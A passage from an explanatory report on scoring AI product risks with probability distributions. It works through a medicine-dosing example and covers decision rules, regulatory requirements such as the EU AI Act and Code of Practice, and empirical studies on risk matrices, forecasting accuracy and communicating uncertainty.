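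Caputo and colleagues propose risk tiers in a similar form, as an X% chance of Y harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for relatively insignificant harm the corresponding figures are 85% and 95%. These are chances of the harm itself, whereas the 20% in the table is the chance that the yearly probability is high. If an injury from a wrong dose counts as serious harm, their 5% should be compared with the mean of 16.3%, which is more than three times as high. A company that writes "tolerance 25%" in its policy should therefore state what the percentage refers to.

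Setting a safety margin means treating underestimates of a risk as worse than overestimates. The Code of Practice requires a margin that covers changes in the source of the risk after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. The company chooses the size, and could base it on the historical accuracy of similar assessments, one of the Code's examples. Suppose the company would accept a yearly probability of 10%, and in nine out of ten past assessments the measured rate was no more than three times the estimate. It should then accept only estimates of up to 3.3%. It should compare the mean of its distribution with this lower limit, because using the top of the interval would count much of the same uncertainty twice.

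The score threshold is the weakest of the four rules because it ignores costs and its result depends on how the template numbers the levels. Expected loss is the better default for ordinary choices about safeguards. An exceedance rule or a margin is worth adding when the harm would be irreversible or too large for the company or its users to absorb.

### When a range straddles the limit

An assessor who can defend only ranges may still have a clear decision. The ranges in the previous section gave the medicine entry a 40–75% chance of reaching the treatment threshold, which looks inconclusive, but they also gave a mean yearly probability of 10.02–25.7%. The expected loss without switching off is therefore at least 10.02, compared with a loss of 10 from switching off. Switching off is better under every distribution the assessor would defend, though only just at the bottom of the range.

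If switching off cost 20, the range would straddle the cost, and the company would need a further rule.

| Rule for ranges | Comparison | Switch off at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against the highest expected loss | 25.7 is above 20 | Yes |
| Act only if even the lowest expected loss exceeds the cost | 10 is below 20 | No |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | 10 if it switches off, 5.7 if it does not | No |

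Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice under a given distribution. The regret from switching off could be up to 20 − 10 = 10, while the regret from leaving the advice on could be up to 25.7 − 20 = 5.7. With only two options, this rule amounts to comparing the cost of switching off with the midpoint of the range, so the company would switch off if that cost were below 17.9.

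These rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. Guarding against the highest expected loss puts it on whoever wants to keep the service running, and acting only on the lowest puts it on whoever wants protection. When the harm is permanent, there is good reason to place the burden on the company, because users would suffer the injury and had no part in the decision.

### What an investigation is worth

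The company could also investigate before it decides. If the cost is again 10 and the investigation reveals the true likelihood level, the company would switch off only at the levels where that is cheaper.

| True level | Probability | Expected loss with advice on | Cheaper choice | Cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.1 | Leave on | 0.1 |
| Unlikely | 30% | 1 | Leave on | 1 |
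| Possible | 40% | 10 | Either | 10 |
| Likely | 15% | 50 | Switch off | 10 |
| Almost certain | 5% | 90 | Switch off | 10 |
| **Average** | | **16.31** | | **6.31** |

Without the investigation, the best choice is to switch off at a cost of 10. With it, the company expects to pay 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 10 = 6.31. The difference of 3.69, or $36,900, is the most any investigation could be worth. All of it comes from the 40% chance that the risk is "rare" or "unlikely", in which case the company would avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

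Real studies are sometimes wrong, and their value falls quickly as errors become more common. Suppose a study can only classify the risk as "unlikely or below" or "possible or above", and is right 80% of the time in both cases. If the company follows its result, the expected cost is 9.05, so the study is worth 0.95, about a quarter of the maximum. A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result the expected loss from leaving the advice on would be 10.9, and the company would switch it off anyway. In this example, a study can affect the decision only if it is right at least 73% of the time.

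### What laws and company frameworks require

Article 9 of the AI Act (July 2026 text, from the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate risks. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. The article does not require providers to state how uncertain their estimates are, and its wording does not rule out a single score.

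The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date would apply to the medicine service if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on companies. A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

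The Code of Practice goes further, but it doesn't require companies to state their uncertainty about how likely or severe a risk is. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough. However, they must explain their uncertainty about how people will use the model and state the uncertainties in their estimates of when their models will reach the next risk tier. They may give these timing estimates as distributions. The required safety margin accounts for uncertainty about the risk only indirectly.

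Signatories must also use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate risks, but the Code does not define that term, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 calls for organisations to report measures of uncertainty with performance test results and to record risks they cannot measure. Neither practice provides a probability distribution for each entry in a risk register. California's law on the most advanced models sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law as covering risks that could "plausibly" contribute to such an event, which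 would mean it quantifies severity but not probability.

| Text | Form of the risk estimate | Uncertainty it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Not specified | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Score, matrix, distribution or other adequate format | On use and timelines; indirectly through the safety margin |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Likelihood and size of each impact | On test results |

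Companies' own frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It draws on the NIST framework, among other standards, but the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Under the older framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework specifies who decides, but it sets no probability at which a risk counts as "sufficiently minimized".

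In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues compare companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025. The AI company Magic came closest to stating its thresholds in numbers. One is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker pays to find a new software flaw. Another is a "substantial chance" that a talented computer science student could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. This threshold gives exact figures for everything except the chance itself. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for such documents published by the research organisation METR, includes the usually missing step of applying safety margins according to the level of uncertainty.

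### Using uncertainty to delay

A company that would rather not act can point to the width of its interval. The medicine entry runs from 0.1% to 50% a year, and a product manager might argue that nobody should switch off a useful service on such thin evidence before a proper study. Suppose the study takes three months and will reveal the true level, and that the cost of switching off builds up evenly over the year. These are the expected costs for the whole year, before paying for the study:

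| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the advice on all year | 16.3 |
| Study for three months with the advice on, then decide | 10.4 |
| Switch off all year without a study | 10 |
| Study for three months with the advice off, then decide | 7.2 |

Studying the risk with the advice on is slightly worse than switching it off for the year and learning nothing. The expected loss during those three months is 5.7, compared with 2.5 for switching it off. The wide interval is a good reason to pay for the study, but not to leave users exposed while it runs. The answer would be different for a smaller risk or a more expensive safeguard, and the manager can show this by comparing the same two figures.

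The Code of Practice briefly addresses this problem in its preamble, where signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle when scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only consequence given is that companies should consider current trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. The Code does not specify what a company should do in the meantime about a risk it has identified but cannot yet measure well.

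### Choosing the summary that passes

A distribution also gives a manager more numbers to choose from than a single score does. Each of these choices could be honest, and each makes the medicine risk easier to accept:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Report the mean level instead of the most probable one | The score is 11 instead of 12 |
| Set the tolerance for "likely" or above at 25% instead of 10% | The entry passes |
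| Assess three months instead of a year | The mean probability is 5.7% instead of 16.3% |
| Split a 10% risk into five separate entries, one per drug | Each has a probability of about 2%, counts as "unlikely" and scores 8 |

The company can address the first three by setting the event, period, summary and tolerance before anyone gives a distribution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise puts setting acceptance criteria in the planning stage, before any analysis. If the company later changes a rule, it should recalculate old entries under both versions. The Code requires a dated log of how and why each report changed, which would make such a switch visible. Splitting a risk is harder to detect from single entries, but Article 9 and the Code also require the overall risk to be acceptable, and the five small risks still add up to 10%.

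It also matters who makes these choices. In the medicine register, the product manager owns the risk and would lose most from a shutdown. A company can meet the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities by having an executive who is not also in charge of products or research support and monitor risk management. The medicine company could likewise have the product manager carry out the response while somebody else chooses the summary and applies the rule.

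When the margin grows with uncertainty, as in the METR template, a company that knows less has to meet a stricter limit, so it gains no advantage by reporting a wide interval. But a team can then relax the limit by reporting an interval that is too narrow. The company can detect this only by comparing old intervals with later measurements. If only 12 of the last 20 measured rates fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them, the company should keep the larger margin, even if the new interval is narrow.

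## Evidence on whether such scoring improves decisions

A full entry for the medicine failure takes about twelve hours of work, compared with half an hour for an ordinary score. The extra work is worthwhile only if the probabilities are accurate, the managers who read them understand them, and those managers then make better choices than they would have made with a single score. Evidence for one of these conditions is only weak evidence for the others. For example, managers may understand a figure that is wrong, or understand a correct one and still do what they had already planned.

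As of December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test of distributional scoring on an AI risk register. Such a test would give comparable teams the same AI risks, have some score them with single levels and others with distributions, and compare their decisions. The available evidence comes from other formats, other kinds of risk and other groups of people.

### The nearest comparisons

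The closest test took place at Austria's third-largest hospital, which was planning a complex new building. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment*, had 75 experts each assess 86 scenarios, such as the loss of key project team members, in two rounds two weeks apart. In one round, the experts rated probability and impact with a single level each, from one to five. In the other, they drew a rectangle on a similar grid of probability and impact, making it larger where they were less sure. The researchers randomized which format each expert used first.

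They then measured how far apart the results were with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. These are averages over the 68 scenarios that described risks (the other 18 described opportunities):

| Comparison | Impact | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single levels against the grid cell at each rectangle's centre | 0.14 | 0.18 |
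| Single levels against the whole area of the rectangles | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Whole area against a pooling rule that favours confident experts | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Drawing rectangles probably changed some of the experts' central answers (first row). The difference was statistically significant in 22% of the risk scenarios for impact and 38% for probability, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Part of the gap in the second row arises because five levels can't match a continuous scale exactly. Part of the gap in the third row arises because the pooling rule shrinks everyone's answers towards one value, and a single value is always at least 0.5 away from a continuous distribution.

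Kutej and colleagues conclude that rectangles add information while staying consistent with the ordinary method, but their combined test finds a significant difference between the single levels and every summary of the rectangles. A second paper, *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025), reports that the rectangles gave systematically different results, particularly for probabilities. Neither finding shows that one format is better, because nobody knows the true risk of losing a key planner. In the first study, Kutej and colleagues also did not measure decisions, and they decline to call any method the best.

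The closest study of decisions about AI tested the content of risk reports. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that produces risk reports for AI models. Developers, designers and media professionals chose between models using the tool's reports and ordinary ones. With the tool's reports, they identified more relevant risks and more ways to reduce them. They also gave better reasons for their choices, although this improvement was significant only for developers and designers. The time they took to decide did not change significantly. The better reasons are encouraging, but the study did not test probability distributions.

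### What readers understand

Researchers have tested how people read risk matrices more rigorously than how people fill them in. The UK government publishes a National Risk Register with five likelihood levels, each about five times as probable as the one below. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments based on the register, with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 comparison questions, such as which of two risks had been made less likely by a larger amount.

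In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers, which was not significantly different from the 7.2 averaged by people who read a short paragraph of text. People who saw a redesigned matrix, whose cells grow larger towards the high-risk corner, did score higher than those who read the text, but only slightly, with an average of 7.75.

The second experiment also varied the labels. Half of the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. Some participants saw the definitions of the levels in a separate key, and others saw them within the matrix or text.

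| Average correct out of 18 | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard matrix, built-in definitions | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Matrix with growing cells, separate key | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Matrix with growing cells, built-in definitions | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Text, separate key | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text, built-in definitions | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Changing the labels added between two and four correct answers in every row, more than any change of format did. The benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that asked "How many times more likely is risk A than risk B?", which the new labels might have given away. This suggests that printing "10% a year" beside "possible" in a register may help readers more than a better chart would. A distribution over levels numbered 1 to 5 would probably leave them with the same misunderstanding.

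Some results were null or adverse. The new labels slightly lowered scores on the easiest questions, which only required reading a value off the matrix. More people said they preferred the familiar numbering (42% against 35%), although those who had worked with the new labels liked both about equally. Most importantly for a register, participants tended to prefer reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood whichever format they saw, so better understanding did not change the only choice about safeguards that the experiments measured. The researchers left the display of uncertainty itself for future work.

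The way scores are presented can also distort choices. *Which risk should I fix?* (Sutherland and Protopopescu) summarises studies of coloured matrices in which people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. This bias was strongest in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. A treatment threshold might have a similar effect. For example, a manager who sees 12 as the threshold may choose a safeguard that lowers one score from 12 to 8 over one that lowers another from 20 to 12.

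A picture of a distribution can mislead readers. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) follows up an experiment in which people underestimated the danger of a wildfire when a map used transparency to show levels of risk. Viewers tend to read darker areas as more dangerous. A team that shades less certain estimates in a paler colour could therefore make the least understood failures look the safest.

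### Choosing with and without probabilities

Weather forecasting provides the clearest evidence that probabilities can improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students decided each night whether to salt roads against ice. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Students who saw the probabilities made financially better decisions and trusted the forecasts more.

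A calculation shows where such a gain comes from. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs $6,000, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. The forecast low is the same every night, but the chance of ice is 5% on half the nights and 40% on the rest.

| Policy | Average cost per night |
|---|---|
| Never salt | $1,350 |
| Salt every night | $1,000 |
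| Salt only when the chance is 40% | $650 |
| Salt only when ice is more likely than not | $1,350 |

Someone who sees only the temperature does best by salting every night. The probabilities let her save another $350 a night. But if she thinks anything below 50% is safe to ignore, she never salts, and the better information leaves her worse off than a colleague who always salts. The experiment was worth running because how people will use the probabilities can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone.

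The medicine company's situation differs in two ways. Weather services can check their probabilities every day, so people have reason to trust a 40% chance of ice, but nobody has checked the 16% in the medicine entry. The students also learned each morning whether they had chosen well, whereas years may pass before an injury, and a product manager may never learn whether the precaution was necessary.

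### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Giving a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly in five experiments reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, showed 5,780 people facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, and a vague verbal statement of it lowered trust more than a range did. These results are relevant to risk scoring because managers sometimes fear that a wide range will make readers distrust the whole register.

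This favours writing "between 10% and 26%" over "roughly 16%, but highly uncertain". However, the experiments concerned official statistics, and readers might react differently to a range of 0.1% to 50% for a company's own product. Readers should also trust an estimate less when the evidence behind it is weak, and the experiments don't show whether people reduce their trust by the right amount.

Specialists in risk communication have views about what to print beside a probability, but they have run fewer tests of those views. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports some consensus that a rating of the strength of knowledge is more informative and trustworthy than other statements of uncertainty, but treats the best way to communicate risk as an open question. In the medicine entry, the "Knowledge weak" remark about the untested filter would be such a rating.

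### What rounding costs

A single likelihood level is a rounded probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined how rounding affects accuracy, using nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts into coarse categories, like those intelligence agencies use, made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so their finer distinctions had contained real information.

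Such studies typically use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the right probability is *p* and someone reports *q*, then

average increase in the Brier score = (p − q)².

On the scale used for the medicine entry, an assessor who believes 25% has to enter "possible", or 10%. This adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to her Brier score. If she believes 2% and enters "unlikely", or 1%, it adds only 0.0001. Yet the second error understates the expected loss from a $100 million catastrophe by $1 million, while the first understates the expected loss from a $1 million injury by $150,000. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone's small probabilities are accurate enough for judging catastrophes.

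A distributional score avoids this rounding because its mean can take any value between the lowest and highest levels. The benefit depends on the assessors. The forecasters in the tournament answered many questions and could learn from the results. If an assessor of a new AI failure can't reliably tell 10% from 16%, rounding loses no useful information.

### Forecasts about AI that have come due

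Accuracy can only be tested on questions about AI that already have answers. The largest set comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well overall.

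The superforecasters and the domain experts both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts had given them 24.6%.

A fair test for bias has to include the events that did not occur, because even an unbiased forecaster can have a low average probability for the events that did. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events, about ten of them will occur, and the average probability she gave those ten will be 10%.

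Better evidence of bias comes from an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews. Forecasters gave full probability distributions for future scores on AI benchmarks. On tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual scores fell far into the upper tails. This matters for risk registers because the forecasters gave too little probability to the scores that occurred, even though they were using full distributions.

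Steinhardt's own predictions and the combined forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, while superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Their good general forecasting record did not prevent these errors in an unfamiliar field. This experiment and the tournament cover much the same period of rapid progress, so they are not fully independent tests.

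More evidence should come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute now also runs. In one round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, participants forecast how AI will affect AI research and how technology companies' valuations and hiring will change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another round, which repeated a question from the panel's first round in 2025 and added one on near-term progress in METR's benchmark of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Repeating questions lets researchers measure how much people changed their forecasts between two dates, as well as how accurate those forecasts were.

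### From short-run questions to rare catastrophes

The tournament also shows that a short-run record may settle little about long-run risk. According to Longterm Wiki, even after structured debate, the domain experts' median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, so their records give no reason to prefer either figure.

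Waiting for the outcome would reveal little about which estimate is better. Humanity would have to survive this same risk in about 112 independent cases before the evidence favoured 0.38% over the experts' 3% by odds of 20 to 1, because (0.9962 ÷ 0.97)^112 is about 20. There is only one case, and nobody would be left to record the result that would support the experts.

Short-run questions also tend to be about how far a trend will go, such as how high a benchmark score will rise. A catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail together, and someone can be good at extrapolating trends but bad at judging the chance of such a failure. The institute's announcement of the tournament's results describes the superforecasters' record as covering short horizons, and their difficulty with AI benchmarks shows that their skill may not carry over even to another short-run subject.

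The survey of 272 experts has a similar problem, although its five-year period ends in 2030. Five years without a catastrophe would not necessarily refute the high probabilities of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues report, because such a period could still be likely if the risks share causes. If governments adopt strong safeguards in the meantime, nobody can score the business-as-usual forecast, because its condition no longer holds.

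### Confidence without accuracy

Critics of quantified risk analysis worry that it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. A study of another AI risk tool shows how this could happen. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people drew up plans for assessing AI risks, then revised them with a tool that brings in relevant past incidents. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 dimensions measured, and everyone whose confidence rating changed became more confident. The revised plans may well have been better, but because participants rated their own plans, the ratings would look much the same if the tool had only made them feel thorough.

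A distribution could also make an assessment look more precise than it is. A chart and a figure of 16.3% from three assessors look more scientific than the word "possible", even if all three guessed. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that readers might take labels such as 625 as more exact than the assessment behind them. They consider vague language the greater danger, because intelligence analysts have understood "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

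The main reply is that other people can check explicit numbers. This is one reason Murray and colleagues published their detailed estimates of cyber risk.

Nuclear power offers a historical example. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one technical adviser had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of its findings. But because its assumptions were explicit, reviewers could criticize specific data sources, modelling choices and statements of uncertainty.

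In this example, explicit numbers made good criticism possible, but it took skilled outsiders with the time and motive to provide it, and the commission took four years to withdraw its support. A company's internal register may never get such a review. If nobody outside the product team reads the medicine entry, its 16.3% will seem authoritative because it was calculated, even though it hasn't been independently checked.

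The reply also supports stating a probability more than stating a distribution. If the company defines "possible" as 10% a year, anyone can later score a register of single levels against what happened. A distribution adds a prediction about how evidence will turn out, which people can test sooner. The two engineers both expected the pharmacist filter to miss 10% of dangerous answers. The first, with her Beta(1, 9) distribution, gave 50 clean tests a 15% chance, and the second, with Beta(0.1, 0.9), gave them 63%. The clean result favours the second engineer's view by about four to one. If both had recorded only "10%", the test could not have favoured either view.

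### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed validation as an open question for AI risk models. A company that has had no injuries can still run several partial checks, each of which tests something different.

Sensitivity analysis tests whether a decision depends on a disputed input. In the last section's example, switching off advice on doses was worthwhile whenever the mean yearly probability of an injury exceeded 10%. The team can remove each assessor in turn:

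| Assessors included | Mean yearly probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.3% |
| Without the engineer | 21.3% |
| Without the safety analyst | 17.0% |
| Without the pharmacist | 10.6% |

The decision stays the same every time, though it becomes very close without the pharmacist. The company now knows that her reasons deserve the most attention, but not whether she is right. All three could share the same error.

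The company can test its estimate by counting near misses, without waiting for an injury. The causal chain for the medicine entry implied about five dangerous answers a year, of which one in ten would get past the filter and one in fifty would injure somebody. That is one injury in ten years. Suppose a pharmacist reviews the logs of 2,500 relevant conversations and finds 15 dangerous answers. The estimated error rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%, and the expected number of injuries from 0.1 to 0.24 a year. The count doesn't test the estimate of how often a dangerous answer harms the person who reads it.

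The company can also watch for signs outside the causal chain. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) recommends such leading indicators and gives the example of a rise in seatbelt citations, which could warn of more road deaths. For the medicine service, a rise in questions that use slang names for the drugs might be a similar warning. The company would still have to check that the indicator and the injuries rise and fall together.

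Assessors can be tested on precursor questions, which are about related events that will be settled sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody's calibration can be checked directly on an event that has never happened. The medicine team could ask whether the next version's error rate will exceed 0.3%, or whether another company will report a dosing injury by June. The best questions are about a step that is also part of how the failure in the register would happen. Doing well on them shows that an assessor understands that step, which a good record of forecasting elections would not show.

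Another check is to ask assessors to predict one another's answers. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about AI systems with subjective experience, experts also predicted their own group's median answer to a question about timing. AI research and policy experts predicted 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. In a register, a similar question would show whether the pharmacist knows that she is an outlier. If she expects her colleagues to say 28% when they say 6% and 15%, the team should discuss the evidence before pooling its estimates.

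Teams can also measure agreement between assessors, but it is easy to overrate. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%, but two people picking levels at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time. The disagreements were still informative because they concentrated on controls that a document described but that left nothing for an assessor to inspect, so the team could fix the rule for such cases.

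Low agreement between raters can reflect differences of principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts who rated AI responses on mental health agreed poorly, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters, who held different views of good clinical practice. Training them to give the same answer would have raised agreement without showing which view would keep patients safer.

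### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial needs risks whose true size the organisers know but the participants don't. The organisers could take AI systems with known kinds of failure and run each one under realistic conditions enough times to measure how often it fails. Teams would receive only the kind of early test reports a company has before release. For each failure, they would fill in a register entry and then decide whether to release the system, add a safeguard or pay for more tests, at stated prices.

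Simply comparing distributions with ordinary scores would not be enough, because the teams that fill in distributions also spend longer thinking. Four randomly assigned groups would separate the possible causes:

| Group | What each team records | Time and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One likelihood level | Ordinary |
| 2 | One likelihood level | Extended |
| 3 | One probability for a defined event and period | Extended |
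| 4 | A distribution over levels with stated probabilities | Extended |

If group 2 does better than group 1, the benefit comes from time and discussion. If group 3 does better than group 2, the benefit comes from defining the event and stating a probability. The distribution itself helps only if group 4 does better than group 3. A manager who adopts all of these practices today can't tell which ones are useful.

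The organisers should judge each decision by its expected loss, calculated from the measured failure rate, so that a team gets no credit for releasing a dangerous system that happened to cause no harm. They should not have a panel of experts judge the decisions. If the raters were as inconsistent as the mental health experts, then by a standard formula about 11 would be needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. The formula also assumes that raters disagree at random, and the mental health experts did not.

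The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of groups. Some cases should pair risks that have the same mean but different spreads, and let participants buy a test or reverse a decision, because this is when a distribution is supposed to help. Others should be ordinary cases where a single probability is enough. A trial with only the first kind would exaggerate the benefit for a typical risk register.

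The people who score risks are often not the people who act on them, so a second stage should give the finished registers to managers. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) offers a model. Participants choose which of two customers should get a promotion, and only some of them see the probabilities of zero, one or two sales. In one problem, these are 84.5%, 14.9% and 0.6% for the first customer, and 81%, 18% and 1% for the second. The second is better for anyone who wants sales, so choosing the first counts as an error whatever the participant's attitude to risk. Managers could choose between safeguards in the same way, with half seeing distributions and half seeing scores. The wording should otherwise be identical, because the framing of an analysis also affects decisions, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out.

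The trial would need about 390 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Decisions by the same team are not independent, so if each team makes 20 of them with a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 1,140 decisions, or 57 teams. At twelve hours per entry and $100 an hour, each of the three extended groups would cost nearly $1.4 million. The managers' stage is much cheaper and could come first. If managers make the same choices whichever register they see, there is little point in paying for the rest.

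The organisers should also publish in advance what would count as success. A full entry costs about $1,150 more than an ordinary score, so group 4 would have to save more than that per entry compared with group 1. If group 4 beat group 1 but not group 3, companies should define their events, state one probability for each and skip the distributions. No such trial could include an unprecedented catastrophe, but it could include failures that happen once in 100,000 conversations and don't appear in the test reports. If the method didn't help teams with those failures, there would be little reason to expect it to help with rarer ones.
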